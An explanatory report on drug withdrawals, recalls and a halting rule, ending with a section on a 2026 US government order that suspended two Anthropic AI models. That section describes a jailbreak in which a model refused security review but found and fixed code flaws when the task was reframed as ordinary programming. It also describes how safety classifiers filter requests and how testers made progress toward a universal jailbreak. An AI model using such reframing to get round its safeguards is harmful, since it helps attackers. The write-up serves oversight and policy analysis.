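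A company can also get a withdrawal reversed through legal action. European regulators withdrew two appetite suppressants, amfepramone and phentermine, but had to allow them back on the market after a long legal fight. The reversal was not based on new evidence about safety or effectiveness.

### Natalizumab

Regulators moved much faster with natalizumab (Tysabri), an antibody that keeps inflammatory cells out of the brain. Doctors give it every four weeks to people with multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease in which the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord. Jones and Katz, in *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, recount the case from inside the FDA division that handled it. When the FDA approved the drug on 23 November 2004, the main trials had involved about 4,000 people, and about 1,100 MS patients had taken it for a year or more.

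Within weeks, the maker, Biogen Idec, reported that two patients in a long-term trial had PML, a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables. The virus that causes PML lives harmlessly in at least half of all adults and normally causes the disease only in people with weakened immune systems. Both patients had taken natalizumab with another MS drug for more than two years, and one died. A patient with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, also died of PML after eight doses of natalizumab.

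Sales of natalizumab (Tysabri) stopped in February 2005, about three months after approval. The company withdrew the drug voluntarily and the FDA put all trials on hold, halting both deployment and development. The evidence was two or three case reports. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* gives three cases as the reason, whereas Jones and Katz describe the third as a later discovery. They acknowledge that the FDA announced only a potential link to the drug at the time and verified it later as more data came in.

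The company then re-examined the records of about 3,000 patients who had received natalizumab in trials, sought brain scans where there was any doubt, and found no further cases. The FDA let one trial resume in February 2006, and in March its 12 outside advisers voted unanimously to bring the drug back. Five of them opposed its use as a first treatment, according to Psychiatric Times' *FDA Advisory Panel Recommends Approval of Tysabri*.

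On 5 June 2006 the FDA allowed sales to resume, mainly for patients whom other MS drugs had failed. Every patient, prescriber and infusion centre had to enrol in a monitoring programme. Before each infusion, staff had to complete a checklist of warning signs, and if any answer raised concern, they needed the prescriber's specific permission to give the drug. If a centre didn't return the checklist, the company generally sent no more drug for that patient. FDAnews (2006) reported that the agency accepted that some patients would still die, and quoted an official calling the return "one of the very rare cases" of its kind.

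### The rule of three

The 1,100 long-term patients had no PML, and yet the drug caused it. A piece of arithmetic called the *rule of three* shows why these facts are compatible. If each patient has a probability *p* of suffering a side effect, the probability that *n* patients all escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest risk that is still reasonably consistent with seeing no cases is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 per cent:

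(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for groups of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who boasted of operations without complications. With 1,100 patients, the upper limit of 3/*n* is about 2.7 per 1,000, so the trials could not rule out a risk of about 1 in 370. If 100,000 people later took the drug, that risk would mean about 270 cases of a disease nobody had seen in testing. To bring the upper limit down to 1 in 10,000, the company would have needed 30,000 patients with no cases, more than seven times the number in its main trials.

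The rule applies only to patients like those in the trial, treated for about as long. PML turned out to be much more common after two years of treatment than in the first two years. *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025) reports a worldwide incidence of 3.43 per 1,000 patients by February 2024. The limit of 2.7 per 1,000 had been calculated correctly, but the incidence was higher because many of these patients had taken the drug for much longer than those in the trials.

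The first cases also left the size of the risk uncertain. Three cases in about 3,000 patients suggest a rate of 1 in 1,000, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000. In 2009, a Biogen vice president said new data showed a risk of only 1.2 per 10,000, according to Practical Neurology. That estimate was far too low, probably because many patients had started the drug recently and not yet reached the dangerous period. Doctors had confirmed 42 cases by March 2010 and 566 by June 2015, according to *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis*.

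Jones and Katz ended their account of the monitoring programme by asking, "Does it really help?" It recorded who developed PML, which helped researchers find out why, though it clearly didn't prevent the disease. They learned that the risk depended on how long a patient had taken natalizumab, whether they had previously used drugs that suppress immunity, and whether they had antibodies to the virus. Glenn and colleagues cite a risk of about 1 in 10,000 for patients without the antibodies and 1 in 113 for those with high levels after two to four years of treatment. Doctors can now avoid most of the risk by testing patients' blood, but hundreds of people developed the disease while researchers were learning this.

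### A simple rule for halting

A regulator facing two or three cases can't wait for certainty, because patients may die in the meantime. It can't halt every drug that attracts a report either. A simple rule is to halt when

*p* × *H* > *C*

Let *p* be the probability that the suspected danger is real, and *H* the harm a halt would prevent before better evidence arrives, if the danger is real. *C* is the harm the halt itself would do over the same period, mainly to patients who lose a useful treatment. A halt is warranted when the expected harm it prevents, *pH*, is greater than *C*, so the evidence threshold for *p* is *C*/*H*.

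Suppose 100,000 people take a hypothetical drug that may kill 1 in 1,000 of them each year, and researchers need six months to find out whether it does. If the danger is real, a halt will prevent 50 deaths in that time. How sure the regulator has to be before halting the drug depends on how well patients can manage without it.

| Alternative treatment | Harm from a six-month halt, in equivalent deaths | Halt if the probability of danger is above |
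|---|---:|---:|
| Nearly as good | 1 | 2% |
| Somewhat worse | 10 | 20% |
| Much worse | 40 | 80% |
| None, for a deadly disease | 60 | Never |

In the second row, the regulator should halt the drug even though the probability of danger is only 30 per cent, because the halt would prevent 15 deaths on average and cause 10. In the last row, the halt would do more harm than the drug even if the danger were certain. No single standard of proof, such as "more likely than not", leads to the right decision in every row.

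Joseph Califano weighed much the same things when he suspended phenformin in 1977, but he had a rough death rate, which regulators often lack. *Impact of Medicines Withdrawals and Revocations on Morbidity* tried to measure *H* after the fact, using medical records to estimate how many people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom had been taking medicines that regulators then removed. European Pharmaceutical Review's *How can evidence-based medicine (EBM) methodology support drug withdrawals* explains that the French and British records left out hospital patients, so the estimates for those countries may be too low.

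*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, warns that using the rule of three's upper limit in this calculation as a precaution can lead to the riskier choice. The limit is close to a worst case, whereas the calculation needs an average over all the plausible risks. Suppose a new drug has caused no deaths in 1,100 patients, and its older rival is known to kill 1 in 1,000. Comparing the new drug's upper limit of 2.7 per 1,000 with the old drug's known rate would keep patients on the old drug, even if the new one were probably safer.

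To calculate that average, the regulator needs an estimate of the risk from before the trial, called a *prior*. Even priors that are supposed to be neutral can give different answers. If every possible risk from 0 to 100 per cent starts out equally likely, the average after 1,100 patients without a death is about 0.9 per 1,000. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about half that. The paper recommends a prior based on what is known, such as how similar drugs have behaved or what the drug does to the immune system.

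The rule also affects whether to stop trials along with sales. Trials may be the quickest way to find out whether a danger is real, so stopping them can prolong the uncertainty and make a halt more harmful. Stopping the natalizumab trials did little such harm, because the crucial evidence came from people who had already taken the drug. The FDA could stop both trials and sales, wait for the review, and restart a trial four months before it let sales resume. Restarting the trial first made sense because trials involve fewer patients and doctors watch them more closely.

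### The case against acting too early

A halt harms patients who were doing well on the drug. Natalizumab was about twice as effective as the alternatives at preventing MS relapses, according to California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri*. Patients outside the trials lost access to it for about 16 months, and some presumably had relapses that it would have prevented. Nobody reports such relapses as side effects, so a regulator gets far more blame for leaving a dangerous drug on sale than for removing a useful one.

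The suspicion may also be wrong. In 2005, Canada withdrew the stimulant Adderall XR after reports that it raised the risk of stroke, then reinstated it when no increased risk was found, according to *List of withdrawn drugs*. In the Yale study, only about 1 in 24 of the drugs with a safety problem were withdrawn. If regulators had halted sales of every drug at the first sign of a problem, they would mostly have halted drugs that they later judged worth keeping with a stronger warning. Onakpoya and colleagues add that withdrawals can deprive the public of effective medicines and weaken its confidence in others.

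A permanent withdrawal also makes it harder to learn more about a drug. If natalizumab had never returned to the market, researchers would have been much less likely to discover that a blood test could identify most of the patients in danger. But a halt sometimes provides evidence. After fenoterol, an inhaled asthma drug, left the New Zealand market, the country's asthma death rate fell markedly, which strengthened the case that the drug had been killing people.

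The Oxford team proposes suspending sales temporarily when a death is reported, asking other countries whether they have seen the same thing, and deciding on withdrawal later. It would also investigate a possible link to deaths on weaker statistical evidence than usual. A short suspension has a lower *C* than a permanent withdrawal, so the halting rule requires less evidence for it. The team doesn't think a single report would necessarily justify withdrawal, and it cites natalizumab as a drug that returned to the market with safeguards.

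How well a temporary halt protects patients depends on the decision to lift it. Italy briefly withdrew sibutramine, an obesity drug, in 2002, after reports of serious heart problems within a year of its European approval. After the drug returned, there were further reports, including some of deaths. Europe and the United States took it off the market in 2010.

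## What happens when a drug company refuses, or a halted drug keeps circulating?

The FDA usually can't order a company to recall a drug. If the company refuses, the agency can go to court, begin withdrawing the drug's approval, or persuade the health secretary to declare an imminent hazard, a power that apparently only one secretary, Joseph Califano, has used. Few companies refuse for long, so refusal has been a smaller problem than leakage, in which people keep taking a halted drug because they can still get it through a route the halt didn't cover.

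### What the FDA can order

*A Dangerous Gap in FDA Recall Authority* (Worst Pills, Best Pills, 2014) reports that the FDA could then order recalls of only five kinds of product: infant formula, food, medical devices, tobacco and biologics. Biologics are products made from living material, such as vaccines, blood products and gene therapies. The FDA could not order a company to recall other drugs, such as contaminated blood-pressure pills.

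In October 2018, during the opioid epidemic, Congress extended mandatory recalls to one group of drugs, controlled substances such as opioids. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification, nondistribution, and recall of controlled substances*, the health secretary can order suppliers to stop distributing a controlled substance, and can order its recall, if there is a "reasonable probability" that it would cause serious harm or death. This is nearly the standard for a Class I recall, but for most other drugs the FDA can only request a recall, even when it decides the danger is that serious.

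Lawmakers have repeatedly tried to close this gap. In 2022 the House of Representatives put a general power to recall drugs into a large economic bill (Rosa DeLauro's office, *DeLauro Celebrates FDA Mandatory Drug Recall Authority in the America COMPETES Act*, 2022), but the provision never became law. In March 2026 Representative Dexter introduced the *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would replace "controlled substance" with "drug" throughout the 2018 law. The bill went to committee and is not among the FDA bills that Akin Gump's *Congress Takes Action on FDA Bills Ahead of August Recess* (2026) lists as having advanced by early August.

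FDA has not pushed hard lately for a general power to recall drugs. In its *Summary of FY 2026 Legislative Proposals*, it asks Congress for new powers over imported devices, unreliable data and several other matters, but not for this one.

### Why companies usually comply

A company that refuses a recall takes a large risk. The FDA can warn doctors and patients publicly, which alone may end most sales. It can also ask a federal court to order the stock seized or forbid further sales. Anyone harmed after the warning will have a stronger lawsuit, because the company can no longer claim that it didn't know of the danger. Carpenter and Ezell also pointed out that a company with other drugs awaiting approval needs the agency's goodwill.

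These pressures are weaker when a company has no approvals to lose. In January 2017 the FDA announced that Hyland's teething tablets, a homeopathic remedy for babies, contained inconsistent amounts of belladonna, a poisonous plant. The maker did not agree to a recall until April. Homeopathic remedies go on sale without FDA approval, so the agency had no pending application to delay. DeLauro complained that the FDA would have needed "an arduous legal process" to force a recall, according to RAPS's *House Bill Seeks to Add Mandatory Drug Recall*.

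American regulators can also find it hard to make foreign manufacturers comply. At a congressional hearing, Representative Frank Pallone raised the case of contaminated eye drops from India that had damaged patients' sight and killed one person. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *FDA Official Laments to Congress That Drug Recall Decisions Rely on Foreign* reports that Patrizia Cavazzoni, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, replied that the agency had no power to order a recall. The coalition, which campaigns for American manufacturing, says over 80 per cent of generic drugs are made abroad. American lawsuits and court orders threaten a foreign factory much less than a domestic one, although the FDA can block its shipments at the border.

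### Elevidys

In July 2025, Sarepta Therapeutics refused to halt its gene therapy Elevidys, though it had a great deal to lose. Elevidys treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that gradually destroys the muscles, mostly in boys. Patients lack a protein called dystrophin. A single infusion uses the shell of a virus to carry a gene for a shortened version of the protein into the body.

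The FDA had given Elevidys full approval for patients aged four and over who could still walk. For those who couldn't, it had granted only accelerated approval, which relies on early evidence and requires the company to confirm the benefit later.

In the first half of 2025, two boys who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. Sarepta stopped selling it for such patients in June, according to *FDA Wants Elevidys Off the Market. Sarepta Said No* (Myshko, 2025). Then an adult with a different disease, limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, died of liver failure in a Phase 1 trial of an experimental Sarepta therapy that used the same viral shell, AAVrh74 (AABB, *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths*, 2025).

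On 18 July the FDA put Sarepta's limb-girdle gene therapy trials on hold. It also revoked a "platform technology" designation for AAVrh74, a viral shell, because it no longer had enough evidence that the company could use the shell in several drugs without making them less safe. Neither step needed Sarepta's consent. The agency asked Sarepta to voluntarily stop all shipments of Elevidys, and the company refused.

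The FDA and Sarepta disagreed even about how the request to stop Elevidys shipments was made. The FDA's announcement describes a meeting with the company, but Sarepta called the request "informal" and said it learned of it when the public did, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta Stands Ground Against HHS Request To Stop Elevidys Shipments*.

The FDA had stronger legal tools than a request. Because Elevidys is a biologic, the agency could have ordered a recall of any batch or other quantity that posed an imminent or substantial hazard. It could also have suspended the product's licence if it found a danger to health. A recall would have had limited value, since patients cannot return a gene therapy they have already received, but stopping shipments would protect those still waiting for treatment.

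Sarepta had a reasonable argument, since it saw no new danger in patients who could walk and both Elevidys deaths were in patients who couldn't. Sarepta's *Duchenne Community Letter* (2025) adds that the third patient had received a different product, made by a different process and given at a different dose. The FDA was concerned about the viral shell that the products shared. If the shell was damaging the liver, patients who could walk might also be at risk, though perhaps less, because they tend to be younger and lighter and the dose rises with body weight.

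A short pause was still probably right. Elevidys is given once, so a few weeks' delay would do most patients little harm, although some might lose the ability to walk in that time. The benefit was also uncertain, because the therapy's largest trial had missed its main goal. Under the halting rule, with *C* this low, even a modest probability of fatal liver damage justifies a pause.

On the evening of 21 July, three days after refusing, Sarepta announced it would pause all American shipments from the close of business the next day. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Update on ELEVIDYS Shipments in the U.S* (2025) gives the company's reasons, which were to answer the FDA's questions and finish work on a new safety label. Sarepta's chief executive also said the company needed to preserve a productive relationship with the agency. It had good reason to want one, because its other trials were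 on hold and it had lost its platform designation.

The full pause lasted less than a week. On 28 July the FDA recommended that Sarepta resume shipments for patients who could walk. The agency had also investigated the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil who had received Elevidys, and found that the treatment was not the cause.

In November 2025 the FDA approved a new label for Elevidys with a boxed warning about fatal liver failure. The label limits the drug to patients aged four and over who can walk, and the agency required Sarepta to follow about 200 of them for at least a year. Sarepta planned to test whether sirolimus, which suppresses the immune system, could protect the livers of patients who can't walk. The FDA therefore halted deployment for these patients but let development continue.

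### Thalidomide in the United States

A company can also evade a ban on sales by describing its distribution of a drug as research. One example is thalidomide, a sleeping pill that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness. It caused thousands of babies abroad to be born with missing or shortened limbs. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. She was concerned first about nerve damage in adults and then about the lack of data on pregnancy.

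At the time, however, a company did not need the FDA's permission to give doctors an unapproved drug for testing, and the agency might not know which doctors had it. In a memoir published by the FDA, Kelsey recalls that Merrell told many doctors the drug was about to reach the market and they need not bother much with records. Its salesmen were mainly trying to get doctors used to the product.

Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster* reports that 1,231 doctors received them, or about 2,000 tablets per doctor. Smith, Kline & French had also run a smaller trial.

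The FDA learned only in stages how widely thalidomide had been distributed in the United States. Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us* and its companion episode, *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*, describe how far the early figures fell short.

| | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Doctors with the drug | 37 named in Merrell's application | 1,231 |
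| Patients who took it | More than 15,000 (7 August 1962) | Nearly 20,000 (later that month) |
| Babies harmed | None (7 August 1962) | 17 by the FDA's final count; about 100 survivors alive today, according to the journalist Jennifer Vanderbes |

The number of pregnant patients is also uncertain. The FDA counted 624 in August 1962, while the Embryo Project Encyclopedia gives a minimum of 207.

### Getting the tablets back

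The German manufacturer decided to withdraw thalidomide at the end of November 1961, and Merrell told Kelsey the next day. In early December Merrell sent a warning letter to the 37 doctors listed in its application, about 3 per cent of those who had the drug. The FDA assumed that no other doctors had it. A later letter to American doctors still said there was no "positive proof" of a link to birth defects, according to The New York Times' *The Story of Thalidomide in the U.S., Told Through Documents* (2020).

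Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962 and mentioned a letter to "all" the doctors who had received the drug. That wording made the FDA suspect that some doctors had not received an earlier letter. In April the heart specialist Helen Taussig, just back from Germany, showed Kelsey photographs and case histories of injured children. The agency then demanded a full list of doctors, which arrived on 25 April. Merrell reported on 20 July that it had completed a recall, but the FDA sent its own inspectors to interview every doctor. On 1 August, eight months after the German withdrawal, President John F. Kennedy told women to check their medicine cabinets.

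The inspectors found that some doctors were on holiday, some denied having handed out the drug and others refused to talk. More than a third of those interviewed had not tried to contact their patients. Many thought it unnecessary after so much time, and some didn't know who had taken the tablets. Patients and doctors had also given tablets to relatives. In one case the FDA concluded that thalidomide had harmed a child whose mother got it from her own father. A doctor in Merrell's trial had prescribed it for him. The agency dropped the case because it would not help a prosecution.

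The FDA accused Merrell of 24 violations, including marketing an unapproved drug, but in 1964 the Justice Department declined to bring charges. The department wrote in its letter that Merrell's product had harmed only one American baby, a claim that someone marked "Not correct" in the margin.

Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide still prevented most of the harm the drug might have done in the United States, even if the true American toll was several times the number of known survivors. Taussig estimated that the drug had injured as many as 6,000 babies in Germany. The United States had more than three times West Germany's population, so the same rate would have meant about 20,000 injured American babies. The refusal did not protect patients whose doctors had already been given the drug, and most of those patients didn't know it was experimental.

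Congress passed a stricter drug law within months of the story becoming public, after years of failed attempts. The law and the FDA's new trial rules of 1963 required a company to submit evidence of safety before testing a drug on anyone, to name the doctors who would test it, and to report any alarming side effects at once. A late amendment by Senator Jacob Javits required patients' consent. Javits had been astonished to hear the FDA's commissioner testify that telling patients they were taking an experimental drug was "up to the doctor". The FDA can only stop trials it knows about, so the modern clinical hold depends on these changes.

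The rules did not end the practice immediately. Kelsey writes that a few years later companies distributed dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO) to large numbers of doctors, and the FDA again learned afterwards who had received it. But the reporting duty has made a difference. Sarepta told the FDA on 20 June 2025 that a patient in its trial had a life-threatening condition, and on 3 July that he had died. Merrell left the FDA unaware of more than a thousand doctors it had supplied with thalidomide for over four months after the drug was withdrawn in Germany.

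### Drugs that stay on sale in other countries

In about half of the 17 official American cases, the thalidomide came from abroad. In 1962, Sherri Chessen, a children's television presenter in Arizona, took tablets her husband had brought home from England while she was early in a pregnancy. Thalidomide had left the British market months earlier, and the FDA had never allowed it to be sold in the United States, but neither halt affected the bottle already in her house.

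A halted drug circulates more widely when one country stops selling it and others don't. Of the 462 drugs that Onakpoya and colleagues studied, only 43 were withdrawn worldwide and 179 were withdrawn in a single country. The other 240 were withdrawn in at least two countries, but not everywhere. Excluding the worldwide withdrawals, European countries withdrew 309 of the drugs and African countries withdrew 63.

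These figures exaggerate how often drugs withdrawn in one country stay on sale in others, because they don't show where each drug was sold to begin with, and a country can't withdraw a drug that was never sold there. The evidence is stronger for the 95 drugs linked to deaths, of which 26 were withdrawn worldwide. Onakpoya and colleagues identified 16 that stayed on sale in some countries after at least two others had withdrawn them.

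Some countries withdrew the painkiller metamizole, also called dipyrone, while others kept it on sale with a changed label. Doctors recorded the first death in 1952, but no country withdrew the drug until Norway and Sweden did in 1974. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999. Countries also responded differently to deaths from liver damage linked to the diabetes drug troglitazone. It left the British market, while American regulators at first kept it on sale and told doctors to test patients' livers more often.

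Such differences can be reasonable. A side effect may be more common in one population than another, or doctors may use the drug for different purposes. A painkiller that a rich country can easily replace may be the best affordable one in a poor country, so the harm of a halt, *C*, is greater there. Two regulators with the same evidence could therefore both apply the halting rule correctly and reach opposite decisions.

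Weak regulation probably explains much of the gap between continents. The World Health Organization found that 39 per cent of African countries lacked adequate capacity to regulate medicines, and only 4 per cent had even moderately developed systems for monitoring side effects. In those countries a drug may stay on sale because nobody can judge whether it should. Onakpoya and colleagues found that the delay between the first report of a side effect and withdrawal was usually longer there too. Weak regulation probably lets more patients take withdrawn drugs than any other failure does, since it can expose whole populations for years, though nobody has counted how many patients took a drug after its withdrawal elsewhere.

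When the FDA refuses an import, American law lets the importer send it to another country, however dangerous it is. The agency has seen importers do this, or try to bring the same goods back into the United States, with commercial-sized shipments, including some of hand sanitiser contaminated with methanol. It has asked Congress for the power to order such goods destroyed.

A halt can also leave a near-identical product available in the same country. Onakpoya and colleagues found cases in which a combination pill left the market while one of its ingredients was still sold on its own. This makes sense if the combination was the problem, but otherwise patients are still exposed to the same danger.

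### Sibutramine in diet supplements

After the obesity drug sibutramine was withdrawn from the European and American markets in 2010, it kept turning up in products sold as natural slimming aids. Its chemistry was public, and factories could still make it. Supplements need no approval before sale in the United States, so a seller could put the drug in capsules that reduced appetite and leave it off the label.

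In warnings issued between 2007 and 2016, the FDA identified 317 weight-loss supplements that contained undeclared drugs, and 269 of them contained sibutramine. Some of these warnings came while sibutramine was still a legal prescription drug, so the illicit trade began before the withdrawal. The withdrawal made that trade the main remaining source of the drug.

This continued use is hard to measure because neither sellers nor buyers report it, but it almost certainly involves fewer people than open sale would. Each user, though, may be in more danger than patients were before 2010, when doctors could refuse sibutramine to people with heart disease and check everyone else's blood pressure. Someone who buys a herbal capsule doesn't know they are taking sibutramine, or how much, and a doctor who later treats them for a racing heart is unlikely to suspect it. The usual pressures on companies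 don't work either, because a seller with no reputation to protect and no drug awaiting approval can respond to an FDA warning by changing the product's name.

### Expanded access

Some patients receive a halted or unapproved drug with the regulator's permission. Under *expanded access*, the FDA can let a patient with a serious or immediately life-threatening disease take an experimental drug outside a trial. The patient must have no comparable alternative, the possible benefit must justify the risk, and the treatment must not interfere with the trials needed for approval. The company must also agree to supply the drug, and the FDA can't force it to. The patient gives consent, and the doctor reports serious side effects.

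Expanded access can cover one patient or, through a treatment protocol, a large group. Large-group access can start to resemble ordinary sale, so the FDA asks for more evidence of safety and effectiveness as the number of patients grows. The agency can also put expanded access on hold, as it can a trial.

The Right to Try Act of 2018 created another route to unapproved drugs that doesn't require FDA permission. Patients with life-threatening diseases who have run out of approved options can use it to seek a drug that has completed Phase 1, unless the drug is on clinical hold.

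Regulators have made exceptions even for some of the most dangerous drugs, including phenformin after its suspension. Thalidomide returned as an experimental treatment for several serious diseases, and in 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy. Patients had to register, and women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests and use contraception.

These exceptions expose people to the same drugs as the leaks do, but they are much easier to tolerate. The patients usually have a serious illness, so they have more to gain, and they know what they are taking. The regulator also knows who has the drug and can stop the supply if something goes wrong. Merrell's distribution of thalidomide had none of these protections. The company gave an experimental drug to thousands of people, most of whom only wanted help sleeping, and when the danger became clear, many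 of their doctors could not identify them.

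## What happened when the US government had an AI model taken off the market?

At 1 pm on 12 June 2026, according to a source at Anthropic, the US government told the company to take two new AI models off the market. By about 10 pm, nobody outside the company could use either of them. The halt lasted less than three weeks. It was the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, and it used a letter about exports to do so.

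Anthropic had released both models on 9 June, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong filters against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. In that programme, organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers can exploit them. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

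| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury secretary about a way round Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic cuts off all customers |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets Mythos 5 return to approved US organisations |
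| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to general release |

### The call from Amazon

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had tested Fable's safeguards and found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model to get round them. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) explains that Fable refused to review code for security flaws but would find and repair them when the researchers presented the task as ordinary programming. The researchers then turned its repairs into test scripts by hand. An attacker could in principle use the same process to find weaknesses.

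Amazon reported this to Anthropic. The government learned of it almost by accident, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else, and they asked him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The White House then asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. The NSA replied that it believed someone could remove Fable's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026).

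A jailbreak report is a little like a doctor's case report on a drug, but anyone with access to the model can repeat the test the same afternoon and try it on rival models too. The government could have had better evidence about Fable in days, whereas regulators waited years for it with some drugs.

The jailbreak was probably not the only trigger. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026)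 relays a single unnamed source's claim that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos 5.

These suspicions would explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Officials could learn little about that model from a way around Fable's filters, because Mythos 5 had fewer filters to begin with and was available only to selected partners. Withdrawing it makes more sense if officials worried that those partners might pass its abilities to China.

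### The dispute over the evidence

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that there was a risk of the models reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. The company had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order, and it called the finding "narrow".

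Narrowness matters because of how Fable's main safeguard works. Small AI systems called *classifiers* check what users ask and what the model answers, and block anything that appears to help with an attack. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. A minor jailbreak unlocks only tasks within this safety margin, which are probably harmless. A more serious one unlocks a particular harmful ability, and a *universal* jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

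Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as minor. Less capable models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when Anthropic gave them the same tasks. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. They accepted that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws, but wrote that the models were "not uniquely good".

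Officials saw a much more serious danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Another official told Axios that rival models weren't national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic and Moussouris looked at what the technique had produced, which was unimpressive. Officials seem to have worried more about what else might get past the filters, given what the underlying model could do. The best public evidence for that worry came from Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute, who wrote that within hours of getting access to Fable, the institute had a jailbreak that drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, it sometimes worked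 for multi-step attacks. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes Davies claiming "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, though it was unclear whether this influenced the order. Anthropic responded to the order by saying that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, though it expected someone eventually would.

Under the halting rule from the drug cases, *p* × *H* > *C*, the case for the order depended heavily on this disagreement. *H* is the harm a halt prevents if the danger is real. If a jailbroken Fable gave attackers only what they could get from GPT-5.5, *H* was close to zero, and even certainty that the jailbreak worked would not have justified the order. But if attackers could remove all the guardrails, as the NSA apparently believed, *H* could have been enormous, and a small probability would have been enough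 to justify it. Margaret Heckler made a similar comparison in 1984, when she declined to suspend phenylbutazone partly because other drugs on sale killed patients at similar rates. Officials compared Fable with its rivals but published no results that the public could check.

*C*, the harm done by the halt, was fairly small for most Fable users at first. The model had been on sale for only three days, and they could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. The harm was larger for organisations that used the models for defence or research. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight. A pause of a few days to test Fable's safeguards would have been easy to defend. Keeping it off the market for 18 days needed stronger evidence than the Amazon report, and so did taking Mythos 5 away from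 defenders the government had approved.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision to have Fable taken off the market "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When pressed on who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards both before and after the changes and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose supposed weakness had led to the decision.

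### How a letter about exports switched off a model

The government first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily, as the FDA did with Sarepta, but the two sides give different accounts of the request. Officials told Axios they spent hours on the morning of 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. The source at Anthropic described a call at 1 pm that gave the company 90 minutes and no details. Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request to "fix the jail-break or de-deploy the model". Anthropic received a binding order at 5:21 pm that day, whereas Sarepta held out for three days before giving in to pressure.

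The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a single company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Kessler said this letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed.

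Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick cited. The first, from a 2018 law, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence users in certain countries.

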